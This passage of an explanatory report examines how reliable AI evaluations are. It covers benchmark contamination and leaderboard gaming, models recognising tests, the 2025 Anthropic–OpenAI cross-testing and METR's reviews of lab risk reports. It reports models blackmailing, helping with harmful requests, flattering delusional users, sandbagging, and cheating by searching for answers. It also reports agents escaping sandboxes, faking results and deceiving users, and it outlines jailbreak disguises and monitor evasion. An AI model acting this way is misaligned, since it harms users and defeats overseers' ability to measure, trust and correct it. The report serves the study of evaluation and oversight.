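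Using separate tests can undo some of this damage. If a model takes three tests whose test-specific parts are independent, averaging the scores divides var(E) by three, which raises the fraction from a quarter back to a half. Running one test three times would reduce the effect of luck on the score, but not the effect of preparing for that test. The calculation assumes that preparing for one test doesn't help with the others, which is doubtful if the tests are similar.

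The formula doesn't cover gains that every developer gets. If all models score 10 points higher because they trained on the questions, their order stays the same, but more of them clear a fixed pass mark. A common test can therefore still be good for ranking models when it is no longer good for deciding which ones are safe to release.

### Rebuilding an old test with new questions

Researchers can test whether scores on an old test are inflated by writing a new version as similar as possible and seeing whether models do worse on it. By 2019 researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure that produced the original test set. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, had crowd workers check them under the original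 instructions, and chose 10,000.

Every classifier did worse on the new photographs, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the much older AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues concluded that years of tuning probably didn't cause the drop, even though it looks like strong evidence that tuning had inflated the scores.

They divided the drop into three parts: adaptation to the particular photographs in the old test, a difference in difficulty between old and new photographs, and luck in which photographs they drew. With 10,000 photographs, luck could account for only about 1 point. To separate the other two causes, they compared older classifiers with newer ones. The newest classifiers dropped slightly less, whereas adaptation should have made them drop the most, because researchers had built them after more years of trial and error on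 the same test. A classifier's new score was about 1.11 times its old score minus 20.2 points, so each extra point on the old test came with a little more than a point on the new one.

When Recht and colleagues used only the easiest photographs they had collected, the scores almost exactly matched the originals. The new test was apparently just a bit harder, even though they had tried to copy the old one closely. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image test, they also found that scores dropped, by 3 to 15 points, and that the best classifiers again lost the least.

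The ranking hardly changed either. On ImageNet, the classifier in first place fell to third and the one in fourth rose to first, but their new scores were the same to one decimal place. In a separate 2019 study, Roelofs and other researchers found little overfitting on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction software.

These findings are good news for common tests, because years of heavy use seem to have done little harm. But the classifiers normally learned from separate training photographs, so the test influenced them mainly through researchers' choices. Language models instead learn from text gathered from much of the web, which may include the test questions and answers.

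A new version of a test can also change which models pass, even if it ranks them in the same order. If a regulator had required 75% on ImageNet, the best classifier would have passed with the old photographs and failed with the new ones, without anyone cheating. A safety threshold on a common test could be just as sensitive to small decisions about which questions to include.

In 2024, researchers made a similar comparison for language models. They wrote GSM1k, a new set of problems modelled on GSM8K, the maths test that the American, British and Singaporean institutes used. The gap between old and new scores varied by model family. If the gap came only from harder problems, families of similar ability should have lost about the same amount. The variation suggests that training had inflated some developers' scores more than others', which would make rankings as well as pass marks less reliable.

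In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 trailed its American rivals by much more on some restricted tests than on public ones. This result is less informative because the restricted tests covered different skills from the public ones. A better study would rewrite a current test of dangerous abilities at the same difficulty and run both versions on the newest models, but nobody seems to have published one.

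### Twenty-seven versions of a Meta model

Chatbot Arena was the most influential public ranking of chatbots in early 2025. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with a formula like the one CAISI used for DeepSeek V4, except that it scores each model against other models instead of against tasks.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Academic labs had none, perhaps because they didn't know private testing was possible.

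To measure how much a second attempt could help, Singh and colleagues submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models from other developers ranked between them. The 17-point gap was well within the margin of error, about 21 points either way for each copy, but a company could have published only the higher score. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Because the versions differed, some of that gap may have been real.

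The margin of error implies a standard error of about 11 points, so by luck alone the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 22 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they don't know how much Meta gained. The versions probably differed in quality, in which case testing them would also have helped Meta find a better model.

Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and had its own models on the site. 404 Media reported that Chatbot Arena accepted some of the criticisms but said some of the numbers were wrong.

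Singh and colleagues want the site to publish the score of every version and to limit each company to a few private versions at a time, such as three. If readers know that an announced score is the best of 27, they can discount it. An institute with a held-out safety test could adopt the same rules, since it controls the test and can count the attempts. Nobody outside a company can count its attempts at a public test, because the company can run as many versions as it likes on its own computers.

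### Practising on similar questions

Visitors to Chatbot Arena can ask anything, but they often ask the same things, which makes the test easier to train for. Singh and colleagues looked at 197,217 conversations that the site had sent to Cohere's models and found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. Companies with many models on the site also see many more prompts than others. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

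The researchers tested whether this data was useful by training three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. They compared each copy with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, and GPT-4o chose the better answer. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
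|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge stayed roughly the same. Singh and colleagues describe this as overfitting, but that may be too harsh. A model that has practised on Arena prompts may be better at answering the people who use the site, and there was little reason to expect this practice to improve its general knowledge. The improvement seems real but narrow, and it misleads people who treat the Arena score as a measure of overall quality.

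Safety training could have equally narrow effects. A model may learn to refuse blunt questions about weapons but still answer ambiguous ones, like those in DualChem. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reported that widely used safety datasets can make models look safer than they are.

### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of both faulty problems and contamination. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and OpenAI wanted to know what was holding models back. It found that some of the problems models did solve were suspicious too.

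OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems that the company identified as almost impossible. One came from Django, a program for building websites. The hidden tests required a new setting called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1, and included a guess that the hidden tests would check for it.

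Those 31 problems are 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the 6 points the best score had gained in six months. Memory could therefore explain the whole gain, though this doesn't prove that it did.

The faulty tests also made contamination matter more, because a model that reproduces the official fix from its training data can pass a test that rejects other correct fixes. As models solved nearly all the problems with sound tests, the remaining differences between their scores depended increasingly on how much they had memorized.

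OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for 15 turns, trying different ways to elicit information about it, while a judge model rated the answers. GPT-5.2 reproduced one official fix exactly from a short piece of the problem description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a third problem and its fix when given only the problem's ID.

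GPT-5 could see the official fixes while it questioned the models, so it could have given them hints. OpenAI used another judge to rule out hints in the most serious cases. But it published examples, not the number of problems each model remembered, so readers can't tell how much contamination raised each company's score. If all three scores rose by about the same amount, the ranking may have remained fairly accurate.

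The contamination originally came from the test's use of problems from public software projects, which many developers train on, rather than from sharing the test. A lab that built a private test from the same projects would have had similar trouble. The benchmark's popularity probably made the contamination worse, because people also discussed and reposted it. To protect a held-out test from contamination, its makers have to write new questions as well as keep them secret.

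OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead of SWE-bench Verified, then withdrew that advice after auditing Pro as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. Contamination was much rarer than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete repair.

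The best models nevertheless pass 80.3% of the tasks, although only about 70% are sound, so they must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests accept incomplete repairs. This was the main fault in 4.1% of tasks by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. Even if the best models passed all of those and every sound task, they would still need to pass other broken tasks, equal to about 4% or 5% of the benchmark. They may have inferred the hidden requirements from the surrounding code or reproduced something memorized.

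Broken tasks can't explain all of the recent progress, though. The pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months. By the engineers' count, going from failing every broken task to passing every one would add only 34 points, so at least 23 must have come from sound tasks. The score is a poor guide to small differences between models, but it is still good evidence that they have become much better at this kind of programming.

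### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test can change its score without any help from its developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of Anthropic's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. Tangermann's *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble* quotes the company's finding that the model "would generally behave unusually well" after recognising a test. Anthropic also suspected that earlier models had recognised some scenarios as fictional and played along, which would make them look worse than they were.

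For dangerous abilities, the greater worry is sandbagging, where a model does badly on a test on purpose and creates a blind spot by hiding what it can do. Anthropic's 2026 risk report discusses a model hiding an ability so that it is more likely to be released or is monitored less, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company also thinks models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

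Experiments on smaller models suggest that recognising a test doesn't always change behaviour in the same direction. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models the same harmful requests with different introductions. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the introduction said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If models behave better during tests, one would expect the drop with a grader, but not the larger drop when the situation was described as real. The models may have become more careful whenever the text suggested that their answers mattered.

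Calling the situation hypothetical had the opposite effect on a few models, and one complied 30 percentage points more often. A safety test that looks like fiction could therefore make some models seem more dangerous than they are in real use.

Frontier models now think about testing very often. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, UK AISI found that in 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. The 96% measures how often Mythos 5.2 raised the question, not how often it concluded that it was in a test or changed its behaviour.

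When a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, that is also becoming weaker evidence that it hasn't noticed. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing could probably notice a test without writing anything about it.

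### Do models recognise public tests more often than new ones?

If models mainly recognise tests they have read about in training, sharing and publishing tests will make this problem worse, and testers should keep writing new ones. But if models mainly notice that a scenario is artificial, new tests may not help, even if they are kept secret.

One case supports the first explanation. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified BrowseComp, a benchmark for models that search the web. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of a model using its knowledge of being tested to cheat. A model can identify a benchmark by name only if it has some way to learn that the benchmark exists. Public tests may also have answers online, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that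 models broke the rules of UK AISI's hacking tests by, among other things, searching for the answers.

One case can't show how often this happens, so it helps to look at many tests. Li and colleagues gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use or close substitutes for it. They asked each model which were which, using up to five questions chosen because they worked well for that model. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test record a higher "this is a test" rating than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

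The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and newer models from each of the three large American companies did better than older ones. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 on 1,000 records, and up to 0.95 when the model in the record was working as an agent. Both studies measured what models can recognise when asked directly, so they don't show how often models think about it unprompted.

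Li and colleagues also compared 13 benchmarks using three leading models. The least recognised was Petri, in which another AI model writes a new conversation each time to see whether the tested model misbehaves. This result seems to favour new tests only slightly. On average, the three models labelled the Petri records as tests about 83% of the time, compared with about 84% for records from SWE-bench Verified, which is among the best-known public tests in the field.

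Even this comparison is weak evidence on whether publication matters, because the two tests look so different. SWE-bench Verified uses real software faults, so its tasks resemble ordinary work even to a model with no knowledge of the test. Petri's conversations are new, but an AI model writes the user's side, which may sound unnatural. Petri is also public, so models may have learned what its conversations are like.

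The models' explanations suggest that a task's wording strongly affects whether they classify it as a test. One record, from GDPval, was a task to work out a business's profits in a spreadsheet, with a note that someone would also grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cited the note as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4's explanation was that the task looked like real work, since real businesses review work too. None of these explanations depended on having seen the task before.

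Nayan and colleagues found more direct evidence that some models react to format. On a standard set of conversations, the best of their 37 open models scored 0.714 at telling tests from real use, compared with 0.819 for people. They then used prompts in which some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked casual. The best score fell to 0.622, and some models that had seemed good at recognising tests did no better than guessing. These models had learned what a benchmark usually looks like. They were much smaller than frontier models, which may use better clues.

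The link between sharing a test and models recognising it is therefore unproven. Researchers could measure it by writing two sets of tasks in the same style, publishing one, and waiting for developers to train new models on data that includes it. If those models recognised the published set more often than the unpublished one, publication would be the likely reason.

If models recognise tests mainly by their format, testers who share methods but write their own questions will have a problem too. Institutes that use the same software may present their questions with similar instructions, the same tool names and the same way of submitting an answer. A model could learn these features from one public test and then recognise every institute's secret tests. Testers can guard against this by varying the presentation and by basing scenarios on records of real work, as Anthropic has started to do.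 Li and colleagues' software works with any test built for Inspect, so an institute could check how easily models recognise a new test before relying on its results.

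## What did one organisation's tests find in another's models?

Varying how a test is presented doesn't help with hazards its authors never thought of, but people at another organisation might think of them. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their results on 27 August.

The companies tested models that were already public, through the interfaces that software developers pay to use. These give more direct access to a model than ChatGPT or the Claude app, which can add their own instructions and filters. Each company also relaxed some filters around its own models that would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the models' own behaviour and don't show how much harm someone could do with the finished products.

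| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| The other company's models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Own models, for comparison | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
| Main subjects | Misuse, sycophancy, whistleblowing, blackmail, undermining oversight | Priority of instructions, jailbreaks, hallucination, scheming |
| Claude's reasoning | Off in the largest test | Usually on |

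### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

In Anthropic's largest test, an AI auditor played the user and invented the tested model's surroundings, such as files and tool results. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, gave the auditor 250 short scenarios to start from. They based their scores on about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and 250 longer ones. Claude Opus 4 graded the conversations, usually without seeing which model was being tested.

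The most worrying results concerned misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack, when the system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives a model for its product) encouraged this. The auditor sometimes needed several tries or a flimsy excuse, but a direct request was usually enough. In a milder case, GPT-4.1 recommended risky investments for a 68-year-old widow who needed a steady income. Those investments would have roughly tripled the adviser's fees. Opus 4 did many of the same things but took more persuading, while o3 and Sonnet 4 were more cautious.

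Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and praise. At worst, models encouraged users who seemed to be having delusions. They usually doubted the user's story and suggested professional help at first, but became encouraging after the user had ignored this for a few turns, so a test with only one or two turns would have missed the problem. Even o3 responded badly in some conversations. In one, a cancer patient suspected an oncologist of poisoning them, and o3 gave detailed advice on collecting evidence but never questioned the increasingly implausible story.

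Anthropic had already reported that its Claude 4 models sometimes alerted outsiders to apparent wrongdoing without being told to. All the OpenAI models occasionally did this too. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought and emailed reporters about executives who favoured luxury hotels over slums. The auditor had made this option obvious by planting a list of press contacts.

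OpenAI's models also blackmailed people in some of the scenarios that Anthropic had designed around Claude's known problems. After Anthropic modified the scenarios to suit the reasoning models, o3 blackmailed people in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. A behaviour first noticed in one company's models can therefore occur in another's, which neither company could have learned by testing only its own.

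Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned". They also tested whether models could secretly undermine human oversight, and the models succeeded too rarely to cause them acute concern. The Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's, but mostly because they handled the test's tools better.

A second AI auditor chose its own scenarios and relied on many short conversations. In its tests, o3 was no better than the Claude 4 models at resisting misuse, although it had matched or beaten them in most of the other tests. So o3's apparent advantage depended partly on how Anthropic looked for problems.

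### OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models

OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude follows instructions in the right order: the model maker's built-in rules first, then the instructions of whoever builds a product with the model, then the user's requests. In one test, users tried to trick the model into revealing a password from its system prompt, and Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. In another, users spent several messages pushing the model to break its instructions, and Claude did slightly better than o3 and much better than the other models.

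Claude did less well against jailbreaks. OpenAI used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises, and asking about the past was the disguise that worked best on Claude. Both Claude models answered a question about which tactics for promoting racism had worked best in the past, while o3 and o4-mini resisted it. Claude's answers covered topics such as segregation laws and propaganda, which are in many history books, so it is debatable whether this was a failure.

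OpenAI's researchers read the answers themselves and concluded that most of the small gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models came from grading errors. In one prompt, the user asked how a landlord could hide his prejudice against families and disabled people. The automatic grader passed Sonnet 4's blunt refusal but failed Opus 4's answer, which listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants and said to apply them equally.

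The scoring rule probably gave such errors more weight. It counted only the 10% of attempts with the most harmful results, or about 120 of the 1,200. If the grader wrongly marked 5% of all answers as very harmful, those 60 mistakes could make up half of the attempts that counted.

OpenAI also told models to act as maths tutors who never give away the answer, then tried to persuade them to reveal it. The two best models, o3 and Sonnet 4 with its reasoning switched off, had different weaknesses. Sonnet resisted appeals to authority or sympathy, such as a claim that the student was blind, more often than o3 did. But Sonnet was more likely to accept claims that the tutoring rules had changed, which o3 usually rejected. A tester who used only one of these approaches could have ranked either model first, depending on which approach they chose.

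### Refusing to answer or making things up

The companies' models differed most in how they handled uncertainty about facts. OpenAI asked the models factual questions without letting them look anything up, and the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70%. OpenAI's reasoning models refused much less often but hallucinated more, meaning they stated more false things as fact. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as Claude.

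On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o3 and both Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers. Suppose each model gets half of its answers right. If it answers 100 questions, it gets 50 right and 50 wrong. If it refuses 70 of them, it gets 15 right and 15 wrong, so the refusals prevent 35 wrong answers but also 35 right ones. Whether that is better depends on what the answers are for. A wrong answer about a drug dose does much more harm than no answer, but someone with a trivia question might prefer a guess.

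OpenAI took the refusals as a sign that Claude was aware of its own uncertainty. On SimpleQA, however, the answers Claude did give were no more reliable than o3's, as one might expect them to be if it were. But Claude may have known fewer of the facts, in which case refusing could have raised its accuracy to o3's level. With web search, all the models did extremely well on these questions, so the difference matters mainly when a model can't look up the answer.

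OpenAI's last set of tests looked for scheming, such as breaking a promise to a supervisor or lying about unfinished work. OpenAI ran each of 13 simulated jobs 100 times. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, and the two companies' models hardly differed overall. Opus 4 schemed more with its reasoning on than off. Anthropic's largest test of Opus 4 wouldn't have shown this, because Anthropic ran it with reasoning off.

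### Tests built around the tester's own models

Both companies warned readers against making precise comparisons between the models, since each had designed its tests for its own models. Testing a model with another company's tests can distort the results in either direction.

OpenAI's staff found many of their prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, then reused them on Claude. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible tricks work on each of two models, but only 20 work on both. If a tester collects the 100 that work on the first model, only 20 of them will work on the second, which will look five times safer even though it is equally weak. Claude's strong results on conflicting instructions could be partly due to this. OpenAI also developed almost all the scheming tests against its own smaller models, so Claude should have had an advantage there as well. It is therefore slightly worrying that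 Claude schemed about as often as OpenAI's models.

Anthropic's software was built for Claude and made models write their tool requests as ordinary text, which OpenAI's models weren't used to. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of the conversations. The software also deleted the models' private reasoning between turns, much like the plain harness that lowered OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3.

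Bowman and colleagues think these problems had little effect on their results for misuse and sycophancy, which depended less on tools. But they don't consider the absolute scores meaningful, because the 250 starting scenarios were chosen fairly arbitrarily. Claude also graded the conversations and could have favoured its own style, even with the names hidden. The high marks for o3 suggest any such bias was limited.

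### How many findings were new?

Neither company published a list of the problems it already knew about, so outsiders can't tell how many of the findings were new. OpenAI wrote that it had already found its reasoning models to be the safest, that Anthropic's results on misuse broadly matched its own work, and that reducing sycophancy was already a major effort. The subjects it described as less conventional were whistleblowing, "bizarre behavior", and the gratitude and quasi-spiritual talk that sometimes appear in very long conversations.

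By OpenAI's account, the outside testers mostly confirmed serious problems it already knew about and found some stranger, less urgent ones. OpenAI has some reason to say it already knew, but its account is plausible because it had many more chances to study its own models. The findings could still be new to everyone else. For example, customers who used GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's developer interface could now read how easily a system prompt led the model to help with crimes.

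Anthropic was less specific about what it had learned, saying that OpenAI's results gave it new evidence on alignment, robustness and following instructions. Anthropic later found that Opus 4.1 was much better than Opus 4 at resisting misuse and moderately less sycophantic, but it didn't say whether the exchange had contributed.

### Would rivals test each other before release?

Bowman and colleagues expected close cooperation of this kind to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. It takes a lot of organising, and the testers often need experience with a model they don't normally use. They thought publishing tests for others to run would be an easier way to reach more developers. Neither company seems to have published a second exchange.

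According to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Risks*, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, proposed in July 2026 that leading labs, including Chinese ones, get one or two weeks to inspect each other's models before release. They would report any dangers to the American and Chinese governments. Musk saw government intervention as a last resort, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*.

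Musk repeated the idea in September, naming xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies. He said it would at least stop companies from marking their own homework. He admitted that it might not be perfect and that his rivals had not agreed to it, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*.

Rival labs are well qualified to test each other's models because they have the experts and the computing power. They also have a commercial reason to look hard for problems, but it could lead them to exaggerate. Two companies might instead test each other less strictly because each fears what the other could report. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly avoided these difficulties by testing public models, playing down comparisons and sharing their results before publication. If a model were unreleased, a bad report could delay its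 launch, and the rival would learn how good it was. Antitrust law may also restrict some of this cooperation.

Timing is another problem. Anthropic and OpenAI tested for more than a month and published several weeks later. In one or two weeks, rivals could probably run their automated tests, but they might not have time to read enough of the conversations to catch mistakes like those OpenAI's grader made.

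### Four labs open their internal models to METR

An evaluator that doesn't sell models has less reason to exaggerate, and companies may tell it things they wouldn't tell a competitor. In May 2026, METR, the nonprofit that tests models for several labs, published its Frontier Risk Report on AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how their staff used the models.

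METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its findings on whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a very small one, but they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

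METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks to assess what the agents could do. To judge whether they would attempt harm, it studied real incidents, the companies' own experiments and the incentives that training gave the models. It put little weight on propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, which were the main methods in the 2025 exchange.

The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents broke out of isolated environments and others faked results. METR concluded that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish a hard task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

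Some incidents had appeared in public documents, some happened during METR's own tests, and companies reported others to METR privately. No set of shared test questions could have revealed the private reports, and no single company could have compared all four. Much of what was new in the report therefore came from METR's access to information.

A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing how well the company monitored its agents. The researcher got past the monitoring with modest effort, but METR thought doing so would be very hard for the models of the time. A test of the model alone would miss this kind of weakness, because it is in the company's other software.

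### Different reasons for the same conclusion

In August 2026, Anthropic published a new assessment of the risks from its models. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment it didn't know about was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

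Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

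A model that is safe because it has good aims might still be safe when a more capable version is trained in the same way. But if it is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious harm, that protection weakens with every improvement.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could criticise the company's reasoning but not uncover problems it had left out. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have censored the review or blocked its publication but did neither, and METR kept its conclusions unchanged.

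METR had greater access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic provided internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

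In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had been harsher about the February edition of the report, concluding in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its rating of this risk as very low.

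Greater access made it harder for METR to show its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the important gaps, but readers have to trust its judgement about the rest.

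Under a separate arrangement from October, Anthropic agreed to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk team. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic can remove only information in narrow categories agreed in advance and can't block publication.

### Did it take different questions or different people?

The 2025 exchange can't show whether the findings depended on the tests or on the people running them, because each company's staff ran their own tests. If OpenAI's staff had run Anthropic's tests on GPT-4.1, they might have found the same whistleblowing, and publishing the tests would have been enough. But Anthropic's staff may have noticed things in the conversations that OpenAI's staff would have considered normal.

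Other results suggest that the questions asked and the people judging the evidence both matter. Anthropic's two AI auditors gave different impressions of o3, although the same research team used both, so changing the method was enough to change the result. Jurkovic and colleagues ran no new tests, but they found the same evidence less convincing than Anthropic did.

The exchange also had no control case. To measure how much outside testers add, we would need to know what the developer's own staff would have found if they had spent the same weeks writing new tests. OpenAI's staff might have discovered the whistleblowing that way too. Nobody made this comparison at the time, and it is too late to make it with those models because the results are now widely known.

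Someone could run the experiment on a new model. A team from the developer and a team from elsewhere would get the same access and time, and each would write new tests without seeing the other's results. Some members of each team would then run the other team's tests, to separate the effect of the tests from the effect of who runs them. Comparing the results would show what each team found that the other missed, but not problems that both missed.

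## Do separate tests miss the same things?

Two teams may be able to use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many hazards they both missed, though not which ones. Biologists count the fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably held about half the fish in the lake.

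The method assumes that a fish that escaped the first net is no better than the others at escaping the second. If some fish are always hard to catch, the estimate will be too low. Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s, when they asked how much safer a critical system would be if it ran several separately written versions of the same program.

### Hard cases make separate work fail together

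Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programmers who all write a program to the same specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion whose program would fail. In AI testing, x is a hazard and θ(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen team's test would miss it.

If two teams work without any contact, the probability that both miss a particular hazard is θ(x) times θ(x). Averaging over all hazards gives:

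P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The second step rearranges the definition of variance. If the two tests failed independently, the probability that both fail would be (E[θ])², so Var(θ) is how much that probability rises because some hazards are harder to detect than others. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the failures are independent only if θ is the same for practically every input.

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of two programs for flying an aircraft, written by separate teams. Landing in severe wind shear is harder to program for than level flight in perfect conditions. If one program fails, the situation was probably a difficult one, so the other is more likely to fail too, even though neither team copied the other.

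The penalty can be very large. In an example with invented numbers, a test misses each of the easier 90% of hazards 5% of the time and each of the harder 10% of hazards 95% of the time, so it misses 14% of hazards (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95). If a second, separately built test had the same miss rates and failed independently of the first, both would miss 1.96% of hazards (0.14²). But if the same hazards are hard for both tests, both miss 9.25% (0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.95²), nearly five times as many.

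The second test adds less than expected because the first has already caught most of the easy hazards. Only 10% of all hazards are hard, but they make up 68% of those that get past the first test. Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help much either. About 6% of hazards would still get past all ten of ten such tests, compared with about three in a billion if the tests missed hazards independently.

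The fish-counting method badly underestimates the number of undiscovered hazards here. With 1,000 hazards, each test would find 860, and about 813 would be on both lists. From that overlap, the method would estimate that only about three hazards remain undiscovered, when the true number is more than 90. Two teams that find nearly the same problems may therefore mistake finding all the easy ones for finding nearly everything.

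Nobody knows θ(x) for real AI hazards, so any estimate of the penalty's size is a guess. Some penalty seems very likely, though, because it would be a strange coincidence if every hazard were equally hard to detect.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with one another. Every program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before it counted as finished.

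Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program they trusted. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. Independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have failed together on only about 126.

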